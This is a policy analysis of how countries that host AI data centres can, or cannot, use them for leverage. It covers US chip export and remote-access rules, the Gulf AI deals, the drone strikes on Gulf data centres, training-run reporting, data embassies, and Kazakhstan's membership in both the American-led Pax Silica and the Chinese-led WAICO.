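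A host could ask for computing power instead. At the price in Nscale's contract with Anthropic, 1% of a gigawatt site is worth about $160 million a year. That share includes more than 5,000 advanced chips, which would transform AI research in most countries. If a government charged full price for electricity rather than giving a discount, it could use the $355 million to rent about 2% of the site for its own universities and companies.

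Norway came close to such an arrangement. The partners in Stargate Norway said in 2025 that the country's start-ups and researchers would get priority access to the chips, and that local businesses could use the waste heat. Nscale has since leased much of the capacity to Microsoft. Such a promise would be more secure as a condition of the grid connection, which stays with the site when the tenants change.

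Selangor, Malaysia's richest state, wants 30% local content in areas such as chip design and cooling systems. Its investment minister, Ng Sze Han, told Jim and Azhar that past projects had "delivered limited spillover to the local economy". The rule makes sense for cooling, which Malaysian firms could learn to supply, but it might have little effect on chip design, since a data centre's owner cannot get Nvidia to design its processors in Selangor. Asking data centre companies to train technicians is simpler, and they have their own reason to agree, since AMRO reports that they are short of people who can manage the equipment.

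Equity lets local owners share in a data centre's profits rather than just sell it power. In Narvik, the regional energy group Nordkraft has formed a joint venture with Nscale to manage the data centre, according to Telecompaper's *Nscale sets up Narvik data centre management JV*. Aker bought a large stake in Nscale, so it will also earn money from the site in West Virginia, which uses no Norwegian land or electricity. Those profits will go to Aker's shareholders, however, rather than to the people of Narvik. Shareholders also lose money if demand for AI falls, and a government that owned part of a data centre would have a reason to regulate its water use less strictly.

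## Who controls the computing power a country hosts

A government can host a large data centre and still have little say over the AI that runs in it. One company may run the building, another may rent the machines, and a foreign government may decide whether either can buy more chips.

### Four kinds of control

A Singaporean company might run a data centre in Johor and rent its American chips to a Chinese developer that is training a chatbot. Malaysia could inspect the building or cut off its electricity, the operator could close the developer's account, and the US government could stop Nvidia from selling the operator more chips. Any of the three could interrupt the training, but only the developer would decide what the chatbot learns and who may use it.

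| Control over | What it allows | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | Granting permits and power, inspecting, seizing equipment | The host government |
| The operating company | Choosing customers, keeping records, suspending service | American and Chinese companies and their governments |
| Chips and their supply | Approving or blocking sales and replacements | The US government, mostly through Nvidia |
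| Models | Deciding how a model behaves, who uses it and when | The developer and its home government |

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) measured the first three across nine cloud companies with about 70% of the world market. It counted 225 cloud regions, which are clusters of large, connected data centres. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, 132 of the regions had AI chips. These were in 33 countries, only 24 of which had chips suited to training models.

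Far fewer countries have the second kind of control. American companies ran 87 of the 132 regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. Most of the chips came from Nvidia. The United States is strong on all three measures, and China comes closest to matching it, but nearly every other host depends on foreign companies, foreign chips or both. The census counts regions rather than chips, and it covers only public clouds, so it misses national supercomputers and the private clusters that some developers build for themselves.

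A data centre operator's home government can obtain data stored abroad. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, lets US authorities order an American company to hand over data it controls, wherever the servers are. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that the company could not guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without France's consent.

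Cloud companies now sell "sovereign" services to governments that worry about this. Stanford HAI finds that such products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI can give a country more control over its infrastructure and data, but often change how it depends on foreign suppliers without ending that dependence. For example, a government may own the building and the servers but still rent the model. When Anthropic suspended two models in June 2026 after an American order, the location of the nearest server made no difference to foreign users.

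### American chip rules up to the summer of 2026

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later it extended the licence requirement to more than 40 other countries, including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, partly to keep chips sold there from ending up in China. In 2024 it offered approved foreign data centres a way to import chips without a separate licence for each shipment. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that the host government had to promise that the technology would be "safe and secure".

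In January 2025, under the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule. It would have applied one system of chip export controls to the whole world. Eighteen close allies would have had almost free access to American chips. Most other countries, including Switzerland and Singapore, would each have been allowed roughly 50,000 H100s through 2027, and more only with special approval. China and other countries under American arms embargoes would have remained shut out.

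The rule also limited where the largest cloud companies could build. A company with general approval from Washington would have had to keep at least three-quarters of its AI compute in the United States and the 18 allies, and no more than 7% in any other single country. That cap would have prevented any host outside the allied group from becoming very important to one of these companies.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that industry and American allies had protested it. The withdrawal removed a cap for Switzerland and Singapore. The Gulf states still needed licences, which Washington began to grant as part of individual deals. This suited rich hosts, because they could offer investment in return. A poorer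 country that needed licences would probably have preferred a published allowance.

Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips could still rent them. In May 2026 BIS (2026) reminded exporters that a company with a Chinese parent needed a licence for advanced chips wherever it put them. But American officials had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A Malaysian data centre operator could therefore buy Nvidia chips legally and rent them to a developer in Beijing.

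### What hosts must check since November 2026

The United States closed much of this gap with BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the work. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's department was therefore restricting China's access to chips while he led the AI talks with Beijing.

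Under the rule, anyone who sends advanced chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know the centre will supply "significant" computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. BIS decides applications case by case.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so a customer reaches the threshold with roughly 760 of them, which draw about a megawatt. At a realistic speed, those chips would take more than ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. The rule therefore covers customers far smaller than a frontier developer.

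A data centre that wants to stay within the rule has to check several things:

- who owns each customer, directly and indirectly, since a Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese;
- how much compute such customers use across all linked sites, because facilities that share work count as one;
- whether a customer's ownership or use of the chips has changed since they arrived, which may require a new licence;
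- whether the customer only runs a commercial recommender system, such as one that ranks videos or suggests products, which is exempt.

Data centres that were already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. If they carry on without one, they may be unable to buy more American chips. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about earlier arrangements "contestable", and companies can send BIS their objections until 19 January.

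The rule also names Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as places where chips are at high risk of being diverted. Any advanced chip going there now needs a licence unless the company receiving it is American or has an American parent. A Malaysian company in Johor therefore needs the US government's permission to install chips, while the supplier of an American company next door only has to file reports. This seems likely to increase American companies' share of the data centres in all five countries.

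Governments face penalties too. BIS will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or tougher chip controls.

### Malaysia's lost customers

Malaysia probably has the most to lose. In the first nine months of 2026 it approved RM123.5 billion (about $29 billion) of investment in data centres and cloud computing, more than a third of all the investment it approved. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) quotes a Johor property consultant who says investors have become more selective but have not fled. Projects that depend on Chinese customers may struggle to get loans.

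A former manager of a Malaysian data centre project told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity under contract in South-east Asia "may not happen". The estimate comes from this one anonymous person, who also suggested that operators may have reserved large amounts of electricity ahead of demand, half of it for Chinese clients. Data centres that mainly serve social media and online shops are safer because of the exemption for recommender systems.

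The Malaysian government has helped to enforce the American rule. Within days of the rule's publication, it said that data centres must comply (CNA, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). On 24 November, after Washington blacklisted the Singaporean company Megaspeed and six related firms, Malaysia advised operators not to host, lease space to or serve any of them (CNA, *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms*, 2026). Malaysia has its own reasons to stop smuggling, since a reputation for it could lead to the country losing its supply of chips, but it was using its authority over its own territory to carry out a US decision.

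Relying on American customers also carries some risk. On 20 November President Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad, and said that a planned site in Finland would not go ahead. Mollman (2026) reports in *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* that Trump had not yet discussed the idea with his officials. The tax would work against the November rule, which makes it easier for American companies than for others to operate in Malaysia.

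Kenanga Research, a Malaysian brokerage's research arm, estimates that about 36% of the large American cloud companies' overseas capacity could move back to the United States. The rest has to stay abroad to be near users, to comply with local law, or until America has enough electricity for it. On that basis, about 10% of Malaysia's planned capacity is at risk, according to Xinhua's *Data center projects in Malaysia likely affected by U.S. reshoring* (2026).

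### What the UAE and Saudi Arabia gained

The UAE and Saudi Arabia should be among the hosts most able to turn data centres into influence, if any can. They have energy, land and large state investment funds, and Trump visited both in May 2025 to announce AI deals.

| | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Offer | A 5-gigawatt campus and $1.4 trillion of investment in the United States over ten years | More than 6 gigawatts of planned capacity and $600 billion of investment in the United States, later raised to almost $1 trillion |
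| Security terms | G42 removed Huawei equipment and sold its Chinese holdings; chip licences carry security and reporting duties | Humain, the state-backed AI company, promised not to buy Huawei equipment; its licence carries similar duties |
| Chips licensed to the local company in November 2025 | Up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s | Up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s |
| Progress by late 2026 | First 200 megawatts built | Humain describes its plans as on schedule |

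The investment pledges deserve scepticism, since the Saudi one is nearly as large as the country's yearly economic output. The chip deals also shrank before they were licensed. In May 2025 Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. G42's licence, received six months later, covered about a third of its yearly share. Those chips would need roughly 70 megawatts, not enough to fill even the first part of the campus.

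There is much less public information on deliveries than on licences. Microsoft has been the most open. In November 2025 it disclosed that its chips in the UAE were equivalent to 21,500 A100s, an older Nvidia model. That is about as much compute as 6,800 H100s, less than a quarter of the 30,000 needed to reach 10^26 operations in three months. Microsoft had also obtained licences to ship additional chips with nearly three times as much compute as those already there.

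In December 2026 Khazna, G42's data centre company, finished two buildings that will supply the first 200 megawatts of the UAE–US AI campus (Nagraj, 2026, *UAE–US AI Campus*). The site is now entering commissioning, when engineers test the power, cooling and servers before customers use them, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. After a year and a half, 4% of the campus's planned capacity had been built, and the campus was not yet fully in service. In Saudi Arabia, Humain was still seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors in September, according to الاقتصادية's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026).

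The UAE and Saudi Arabia helped persuade the United States to license chips that it had previously held back. Nvidia also wanted the sales, and the Trump administration wanted other countries to use American technology instead of Chinese. But few other hosts could have offered as much money, and without it G42 and Humain would have struggled to get their direct licences.

The two Gulf states gained access to chips, but they do not appear to have changed how American developers test or release their models. The United States may have had more influence on Gulf companies, since G42 cut its ties with Chinese suppliers and companies. The November rule also restored the formal licence requirement for a group of countries including both Gulf states, so Washington can still reconsider each shipment. It has less control over what runs on the chips. Humain, for example, uses a Chinese model.

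Investing in OpenAI could also give Abu Dhabi some influence over the company. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, reports that funds from the region were discussing joining a $20–30 billion financing round for OpenAI. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state fund, already owns shares in the company. A minority shareholder can ask questions and may be listened to, but it cannot decide when a model is safe to release.

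### What the war did to Gulf data centres

On 1 March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran attacked data centres belonging to Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), with drones. AWS told reporters that drones had "directly struck" two in the UAE and that another, landing nearby, had damaged a third in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, called it the first confirmed military attack on a large cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

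Cloud companies divide each region into zones with separate buildings and power, so customers can keep working if one fails. The attack knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE at once. Some services were still disrupted in September.

In April Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE, OpenAI's part of the campus near Abu Dhabi, as a target. A map in the video showed the site beside Al Dhafra Air Base, where American aircraft are stationed. By September the UAE was planning to replace the single campus with smaller sites around the country, according to *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026). Officials were considering underground halls, thicker concrete and air defences, and wanted to put the most sensitive military computing inside mountains.

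*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, relies on six unnamed people. Reuters could not establish whether the UAE had approved the new plan or what it would cost. Work on the existing campus continued after the builders took measures to protect their staff.

Several small sites are harder to destroy than one large one, but they are less convenient for training models, which needs thousands of chips close together. The dispersed network may therefore be better for running models than for training them. The UAE would also have to pay for more power lines and guards.

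American companies and forces helped make the UAE attractive as a host, but they also gave Iran a reason to attack it. A host with no American base nearby might face less risk, though a large data centre anywhere could become a target for a country whose enemy uses it.

### The obsolescing bargain

The economist Raymond Vernon argued in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) that a host country's bargaining position improves once a foreign company has built something expensive there. Scholars call this the obsolescing bargain. Before a mining company invests, it can choose among countries and does not know whether the mine will be profitable, so a government has to offer generous terms. Once the mine is working, that risk has gone and the company cannot move the mine, so the government can raise taxes, demand shares or take it over.

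In the decades after the Second World War, Chile raised taxes on the American companies that mined its copper. It bought 51% of the largest mines in the late 1960s and nationalised them in 1971. By then Chile had engineers who could run the mines, and it could sell the copper on the world market.

*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares countries' efforts to control AI with their earlier fight for control of oil. Oil is useful to whoever pumps it, but a government that seizes an AI data centre gets ageing machines and no right to the models on them. Vernon's argument that host countries gain power over time also works less well outside mining and oil. In a 1987 study of manufacturing in developing countries, Stephen Kobrin found no such general tendency, because companies kept bringing in new technology that the host could not get elsewhere.

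AI data centres resemble Kobrin's factories more than Chile's mines. Chips make up most of the cost of a site and may need replacing after about five years. A host under American licensing needs Washington's approval to obtain replacements. The company can also copy a model to another country in minutes and erase it from the servers it leaves behind.

### One gigawatt against twenty

Suppose a company has 20 gigawatts of data centres, including one gigawatt in a small country. In Epoch AI's model, that gigawatt costs about $8.5 billion a year, with $7.2 billion going to chips and other computing hardware, $0.6 billion to electricity and $0.7 billion to the buildings and everything else. If the work done there is worth exactly what it costs, the company's loss from leaving depends on when it leaves.

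| When the company leaves | What it loses |
|---|---|
| Before construction | Some time and planning costs |
| After installing new chips that it cannot take with it | About $7.9 billion a year |
| When the chips need replacing | About $0.7 billion a year |

The second row shows Vernon's bargain. The company has already paid for everything except the electricity, so it would accept a new tax of $1 billion a year rather than leave. But within a few years it reaches the situation in the third row, where it must spend another $30 billion on hardware and can put it in a country without the tax. If the host collected the tax for three years and then lost the site, it would lose about $600 million a year in electricity sales. The tax could still be worthwhile if other customers wanted the power.

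The host would have more trouble using the site to change the company's conduct elsewhere. Suppose it threatens to cut off the power unless the company delays every new model worldwide until local experts have tested it. The company's 20 gigawatts of computing cost $170 billion a year. If the delay reduced the value of that computing by 5%, the company would lose $8.5 billion a year, more than it would lose by giving up the site, so it would refuse. If it were adding 10 gigawatts a year, it could also replace the lost capacity with about five weeks of construction.

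A cheaper demand looks more promising. An extra safety test costing $10 million is trivial beside a loss of $7.9 billion, so the company should agree if it believes the host would cut off the power. It may doubt this, because the host would lose its largest electricity customer and frighten other investors, and Washington might refuse to license more chips. The company would also worry that agreeing would encourage other hosts to make their own demands. No host government appears to have tried this approach.

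A host country would gain little by seizing the servers. Transferring them to a local company would require an American licence, and Nvidia could not legally send advanced chips to replace any that failed.

Scarce electricity is the best reason to think that a host could keep some leverage. A company that would have to wait three years for a grid connection elsewhere cannot easily leave, even when its chips are worn out. Malaysia has raised electricity charges and rejected many data centre proposals while investment kept growing. This is some evidence that hosts can improve their local terms, though they have not yet used that leverage to gain a say over AI models.

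### Asking hosts to report large training runs

Researchers have proposed that governments use data centres to find out who is training powerful models. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Lennart Heim and colleagues suggest that companies providing compute could keep records of their customers, verify what those customers report and sometimes enforce rules against them. A host country could require this by law for every data centre on its territory, whatever the operator's nationality.

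A data centre operator knows who pays for its machines, how many each customer uses and for how long, and how much power the machines draw. It can therefore spot a customer who takes over thousands of chips for weeks, without having to read the customer's data, which may be encrypted. However, it usually could not tell a medical model from one that helps hackers. To find out, the host country would need access to the model and people able to test it.

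An inspector would need to receive a report before a training run starts, because a monthly report might arrive after the developer had finished a frontier model and moved it abroad. A gigawatt site holds about 500,000 chips. Even if each were no faster than an H100, together they could perform 10^26 operations in under six days.

The Biden administration briefly had such a system at home. An executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations and very large computing clusters to the government. It also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained powerful models. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, before the cloud reporting rules were final.

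The November 2026 rule may make it easier for operators to report to host governments, because operators already have to investigate their customers and track how those customers use compute. Malaysia or Brazil could ask for a copy of the same records. But they would mostly learn about customers with Chinese links, because the United States designed the checks to find those customers.

The largest problem is that developers can train almost anywhere. A single host that demanded to inspect large training runs would probably lose them to other countries, while keeping the data centres that serve its own users. Asking developers only for a simple, confidential notice might not drive any away, and the government would learn that a powerful model was in the country. In an emergency, such as a model on local servers attacking other computers, this information could help officials decide which building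 to disconnect, though they could not stop copies running elsewhere.

### Data embassies

Some hosts are offering to give up part of their control through data embassies, which are servers in one country that operate under another country's law. Estonia arranged the first one with Luxembourg in 2017 so that a backup of its government data, including its population and land registers, would survive an invasion or a cyberattack. Luxembourg agreed to protect the backup much as it would protect an embassy, and its police may not enter the server room without Estonia's permission.

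In April 2025 Saudi Arabia published a draft law that would extend the idea to AI. A foreign government could have its own data centre under its own law, or share one that a company runs under an agreement between the two states. In a third version, private customers could choose an approved foreign country's law to govern their data, and Saudi courts would help enforce that country's orders.

This could attract governments that have too little electricity for a large data centre at home but do not want their data under Saudi law. The host would earn money from the land and power but would have to give up the right to search the servers, one of the few powers that hosting gives it. It could not easily promise these governments privacy and also inspect their training runs, unless the agreement made an exception for very large runs.

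The guest country does not gain full control either. If an American company operates the servers, the CLOUD Act may still apply, and the chips still need American licences. The treaty binds only the two governments that sign it, so in a war it does not bind a third country that attacks the site. Bahrain passed a law in 2018 that lets foreign cloud customers keep their data under their own country's law, but this legal protection did not stop an Iranian drone from coming down beside Amazon's data centre there.

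## Joining the American group, the Chinese group or both

A country that hosts data centres still has to get its chips and models from abroad, usually from the United States or China. Each power now runs a group of partner countries and offers them better access to its technology. Kazakhstan is the only country known to have joined both.

### What the two groups offer

| | Pax Silica | World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO) |
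|---|---|---|
| Founded | December 2025, by a declaration | July 2026, by a treaty |
| Members | Seven at first, 25 by August 2026 | 29 at first, at least 34 by the end of July 2026 |
| What members promise | To work together on supply chains, investment security and the protection of technology | To work together on access to AI and its safe and ethical use |
| What they hope to receive | American technology, investment and easier shipping | Training, open models and shared applications |
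| Who leads | The US State Department convenes the meetings | China started it and hosts the headquarters in Shanghai |

Pax Silica's founders were the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel (ITIF, *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution*, 2026). The European Union joined on 25 June 2026 (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). The founding declaration is about a page and a half long (full text in Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit*, 2025). Signatories say they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology, from minerals and energy to frontier models. They also agree that they should cooperate to protect sensitive technologies from "undue access, influence, or control". The declaration contains no governing body, voting rules,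 commitment to supply anyone with a set number of chips, or ban on joining a rival group.

Members have received little so far. ORF America's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* finds few tangible results, though it praises a training initiative with Stanford University. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not confirm that any had been spent. The full $250 million would build less than 6 megawatts of AI data centre at Epoch AI's estimate of costs. The State Department has also invited bids for a system to verify cargo in Panama and speed up approved shipments. The National (2026) reported that in June Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, announced a "Pax Pass" for partners that ship valuable AI goods.

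Belonging to the group can also provoke opposition at home. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines protested against a proposed Pax Silica hub about the size of 3,000 football fields.

The United States has a separate programme for selling complete AI systems abroad, the American AI Exports Program, which President Trump ordered in July 2025. Groups of companies propose a package that combines chips, data storage, models, security and applications, and name the countries they want to sell it to. The Commerce Department picks the packages that the government will promote, and federal agencies can then help with loans and guarantees. The buyer gets a working system without having to assemble the parts, but American export licensing rules still apply. A country does not have to join Pax Silica to buy a package, though both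 are meant to spread American technology.

WAICO is a more formal body. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and works by "extensive consultation", a phrase that does not settle who prevails when members disagree. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) says its aims include widening access to AI and promoting safe and ethical systems. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Russia, Brazil, Pakistan and Ethiopia were among the founders and that the UN secretary-general attended the signing. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

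China's offer to poorer countries is more specific than America's. It includes 5,000 training places, centres for developing AI applications and a weather-forecasting system for 30 countries, according to IANS's *Pax Silica and WAICO may herald new era of bloc politics* (2026). The Times of Central Asia reports that Chinese President Xi Jinping has also promoted China's open-weight models as a more accessible choice. Once a government has downloaded a model, the developer cannot take it back. But anyone can download one without joining WAICO, so the models give governments more reason to use Chinese technology than to sign the treaty.

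### Kazakhstan's two signatures

On 25 June 2026 Kazakhstan's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington. The Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative* (2026) records that he also signed a statement on the AI Opportunity Partnership, a related American scheme to spread AI use. Three weeks later Kazakhstan signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai. The next day its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, sat beside Xi at the World AI Conference, spoke second and opened in Mandarin, according to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*.

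This continues an old policy that the Belfer Center calls "double-hedging". Kazakhstan leans towards China to limit its dependence on Russia, and towards the United States, Europe, Turkey and others to limit its dependence on both neighbours. It also wants another industry alongside oil, which makes up about half its exports.

The largest American project is a "Data Center Valley" at Ekibastuz, a coal-mining town with large power stations. In June the government and the state-backed telecoms company Kazakhtelecom signed framework agreements with Firebird, an American data-centre developer that works with Nvidia. The plan is for 100,000 Nvidia chips and an investment of up to $10 billion. RUSI reports that the site is under construction, but on 2 October the companies signed only an initial agreement to build a data centre there. Madiyev wants 186 megawatts running in 2027.

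That much power could run roughly 90,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The minister expects to finish most of the project within about 15 months of the October agreement. Norway's site at Narvik, which had a committed tenant and an experienced builder, will take longer to reach 100 megawatts. So far Kazakhstan has two national supercomputers with older Nvidia H200 chips, and the first started late because the country had to wait for an American export licence.

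Kazakh officials put Chinese direct investment at a record $2.8 billion in 2025, according to AsiaOne's *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026). This is hard to compare with the $10 billion, because it covers the whole economy for one year, while the $10 billion is planned for a single site over several years. RUSI finds that China supplies parts of several layers of Kazakhstan's AI systems. But the two best-known Kazakh-language models, KazLLM and Sherkala, build on weights published by Meta, and Google has agreed to run cloud equipment in Astana.

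The dates make it hard to credit either sum to membership of both groups. The Chinese record came in 2025, before WAICO existed, and Kazakhstan signed the Firebird agreements in June, before it joined WAICO in July. Kazakhstan's willingness to deal with everyone may have helped attract both investors, but it was known for this long before it signed either group's document.

### Washington's warning

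On 14 August Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 countries that signed its AI Opportunity Statement. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," the draft read, as quoted in bne IntelliNews' *Washington may force Kazakhstan to choose between competing US, China AI alliances*. The draft told them to "choose deliberately" between the American and Chinese groups. The department had not sent the letter and could still change it.

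By October the department was making the point openly, telling the Associated Press that countries "can't be trusted partners in Pax Silica while substantively engaging in" initiatives with a competing vision, AsiaOne reported. China's embassy in Washington replied that "AI should not be owned by major countries" and that the two powers should stop guarding against each other. The American demand goes beyond the declaration Kazakhstan signed. It is also open to dispute, since a government could attend WAICO's meetings and deny that it was "substantively engaging".

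Kazakhstan has not given way to American pressure. Tokayev argued against dividing technology along geopolitical lines in an interview with Xinhua, China's state news agency. bne IntelliNews (2026) reports that Uzbekistan, which has signed up to WAICO and wants more American technology, also resisted. An analyst quoted by RFE/RL (2026) warned that the pressure could easily backfire and doubted that Astana would pick Washington over Beijing on certain questions.

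There is no public record of either power expelling or penalising a country for joining the other's group. The Times of Central Asia found no public evidence that Washington had formally required Kazakhstan to choose. The October agreement at Ekibastuz came seven weeks after news of the draft letter, so the threat did not stop the project.

Kazakhstan was not among the ten Pax Silica members that signed the San Francisco Declaration, a plan for closer cooperation on protecting technology and infrastructure, on 15 November. Its absence may be a sign of a penalty, but about fourteen other members did not sign either. The ten were the seven founders plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, a group to which Kazakhstan had never belonged. They signed at what the State Department called a founders' retreat, according to The Hitavada's *Ahead of QUAD* (2026). *San Francisco Declaration Can't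 Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called the ten "an exclusive small circle".

The American chip rule of November 2026 does not look like punishment for joining WAICO either. It named Indonesia and Brazil, both founding members of WAICO, as places where chips might be diverted, but also Singapore, a founding member of Pax Silica.

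The United States has punished hedging before. In July 2019 it removed Turkey, a NATO ally, from the F-35 fighter programme for buying the Russian S-400 air-defence system, which American officials feared would collect data on how to detect the aircraft. Turkey lost the jets it had ordered and its role making parts. The UAE company G42 avoided a similar loss by removing its Huawei equipment before it received American chips. In both cases the American government objected to equipment that it thought could expose American technology. It has less reason to penalise a country for joining an organisation in Shanghai, but it might well penalise one for hosting a large Chinese-run computing site beside the Nvidia chips at Ekibastuz.

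### Indonesia, Singapore and Saudi Arabia

Indonesia has joined WAICO but not Pax Silica. It has nickel and copper, which makers of batteries and electrical equipment need. Mari Pangestu, vice chair of Indonesia's National Economic Council, said the country "should be able to be part of both" and choose the best system, according to AsiaOne. Indonesia has less to lose than Kazakhstan from the State Department's warning because it has no place in Pax Silica to give up, but joining Pax Silica would now be harder if Washington holds to its position.

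Singapore started in the American group, having helped to found Pax Silica. In October 2026 its government said it was considering joining WAICO, the Chinese group. It signed the San Francisco Declaration the next month, so merely considering WAICO had not kept it out of the American inner circle. Singapore may gain more by staying undecided than by joining, because China has a reason to keep courting it and the United States has a reason not to offend it. Both reasons would weaken if it joined WAICO.

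Saudi Arabia hedges by combining American chips with a Chinese model. Its state-backed company Humain is filling data centres with Nvidia chips, and in September it unveiled a platform built on a Chinese company's open model. This works because software written for Nvidia chips can run models from almost anywhere. Using the Chinese model did not break Humain's promise to avoid Huawei equipment. Shkurti Özdemir (2026) argues in *WAICO confronts Pax Silica* that countries are managing separate dependencies, from minerals to legal norms, and do not need to choose one side for all of them. The Saudi approach fits this argument well, but it would fail if Washington extended its conditions on chips to the models that run on them.

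### What hedging buys and what it costs

The main argument for hedging is that two competing suppliers will make better offers than one. Kyle Chan of Brookings told the Associated Press that Beijing has to court other countries to build a coalition, while Washington already has a network of allies. He said this gives power to "swing countries". There is still little evidence that hedging brings better offers. Kazakhstan received a seat beside Xi and a large American investment plan in the same summer, but nobody has shown that either power improved its offer because of the other.

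Protection against being cut off is a stronger reason. A government with an open model on its own servers could have continued its most important work when Anthropic suspended two models in June 2026.

How much it is worth spending on a backup depends on the layer. Suppose a tax agency would lose $40 million if its American model disappeared for a month, and expects this to happen once in twenty years, for an average loss of $2 million a year. Keeping a Chinese open model ready on servers it already owns might cost less. A second data centre with Chinese chips would cost far more, and engineers would have to adapt software tuned for Nvidia chips to run well on Huawei's. Hedging therefore makes more sense for models than for chips. The backup model need not be Chinese, as Kazakhstan's use of Meta's weights shows.

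The main drawback of hedging is lost trust. An American company may hesitate to put its newest models in a country whose officials work closely with Beijing, and a Chinese company may fear that the same country will pass the company's plans to Washington. Such decisions rarely become public, so a country might never learn that it had missed an investment. The absence of announced penalties therefore doesn't prove that hedging does no harm. Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat now at Harvard, told the Associated Press that "everyone is hedging" but that Kazakhstan is in a "very precarious spot".

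Hedging also gets more expensive if the two systems grow apart. IANS describes a risk of parallel digital worlds, one centred on Washington and the other on Beijing. If each required its own security checks, data rules and equipment, a small country would have to train officials and engineers for both. Kazakhstan, with 21 million people and a young AI industry, would struggle to do this well.

### When a country between two blocs can bargain

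A country has bargaining power with the United States and China if each wants it in its group, it can credibly turn either of them down, and neither can easily replace it.

Suppose a country sells a mineral that American manufacturers could get elsewhere for an extra $50 million a year. Washington should concede at most $50 million a year to keep the country in its group, however much the mineral is worth to the manufacturers. If China would offer $30 million a year for the same supply, the country can hold out for between $30 million and $50 million from Washington. But if leaving the American group would also cost the country $100 million a year in lost chips and software, Washington can ignore the threat, because the country would be $70 million a year worse off after taking China's offer.

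Kazakhstan meets the first condition. American officials held talks on critical minerals in Astana in June, and the US government sees the country as a possible supplier of minerals for chips. China wants a respected neighbour in its new organisation and a reliable partner for its trade routes to Europe.

Kazakhstan is less able to refuse. It depends on Nvidia chips for computing power, and those chips need American licences. It also cannot risk a quarrel with China, which lies across a border of more than 1,700 kilometres and accounts for a large part of its trade. Its dependence on China helps it a little in Washington, because it can truthfully say that leaving WAICO would be too damaging. It can also refuse, for example, a Chinese cloud contract or an American demand for exclusive mining rights without leaving either group.

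Developers can find electricity elsewhere, but Kazakhstan's uranium is harder to replace. Kazakhstan mines about two-fifths of the world's supply, and a new mine elsewhere could take a decade to open. Nuclear plants are one way to power data centres, so Kazakhstan's bargaining power in AI comes mostly from its mines and its location, which it had before it joined either group. It can probably use them to get chips and investment. But a threat to withhold uranium until an AI developer tests its models differently would hurt Kazakhstan's own exports, and few would believe it.

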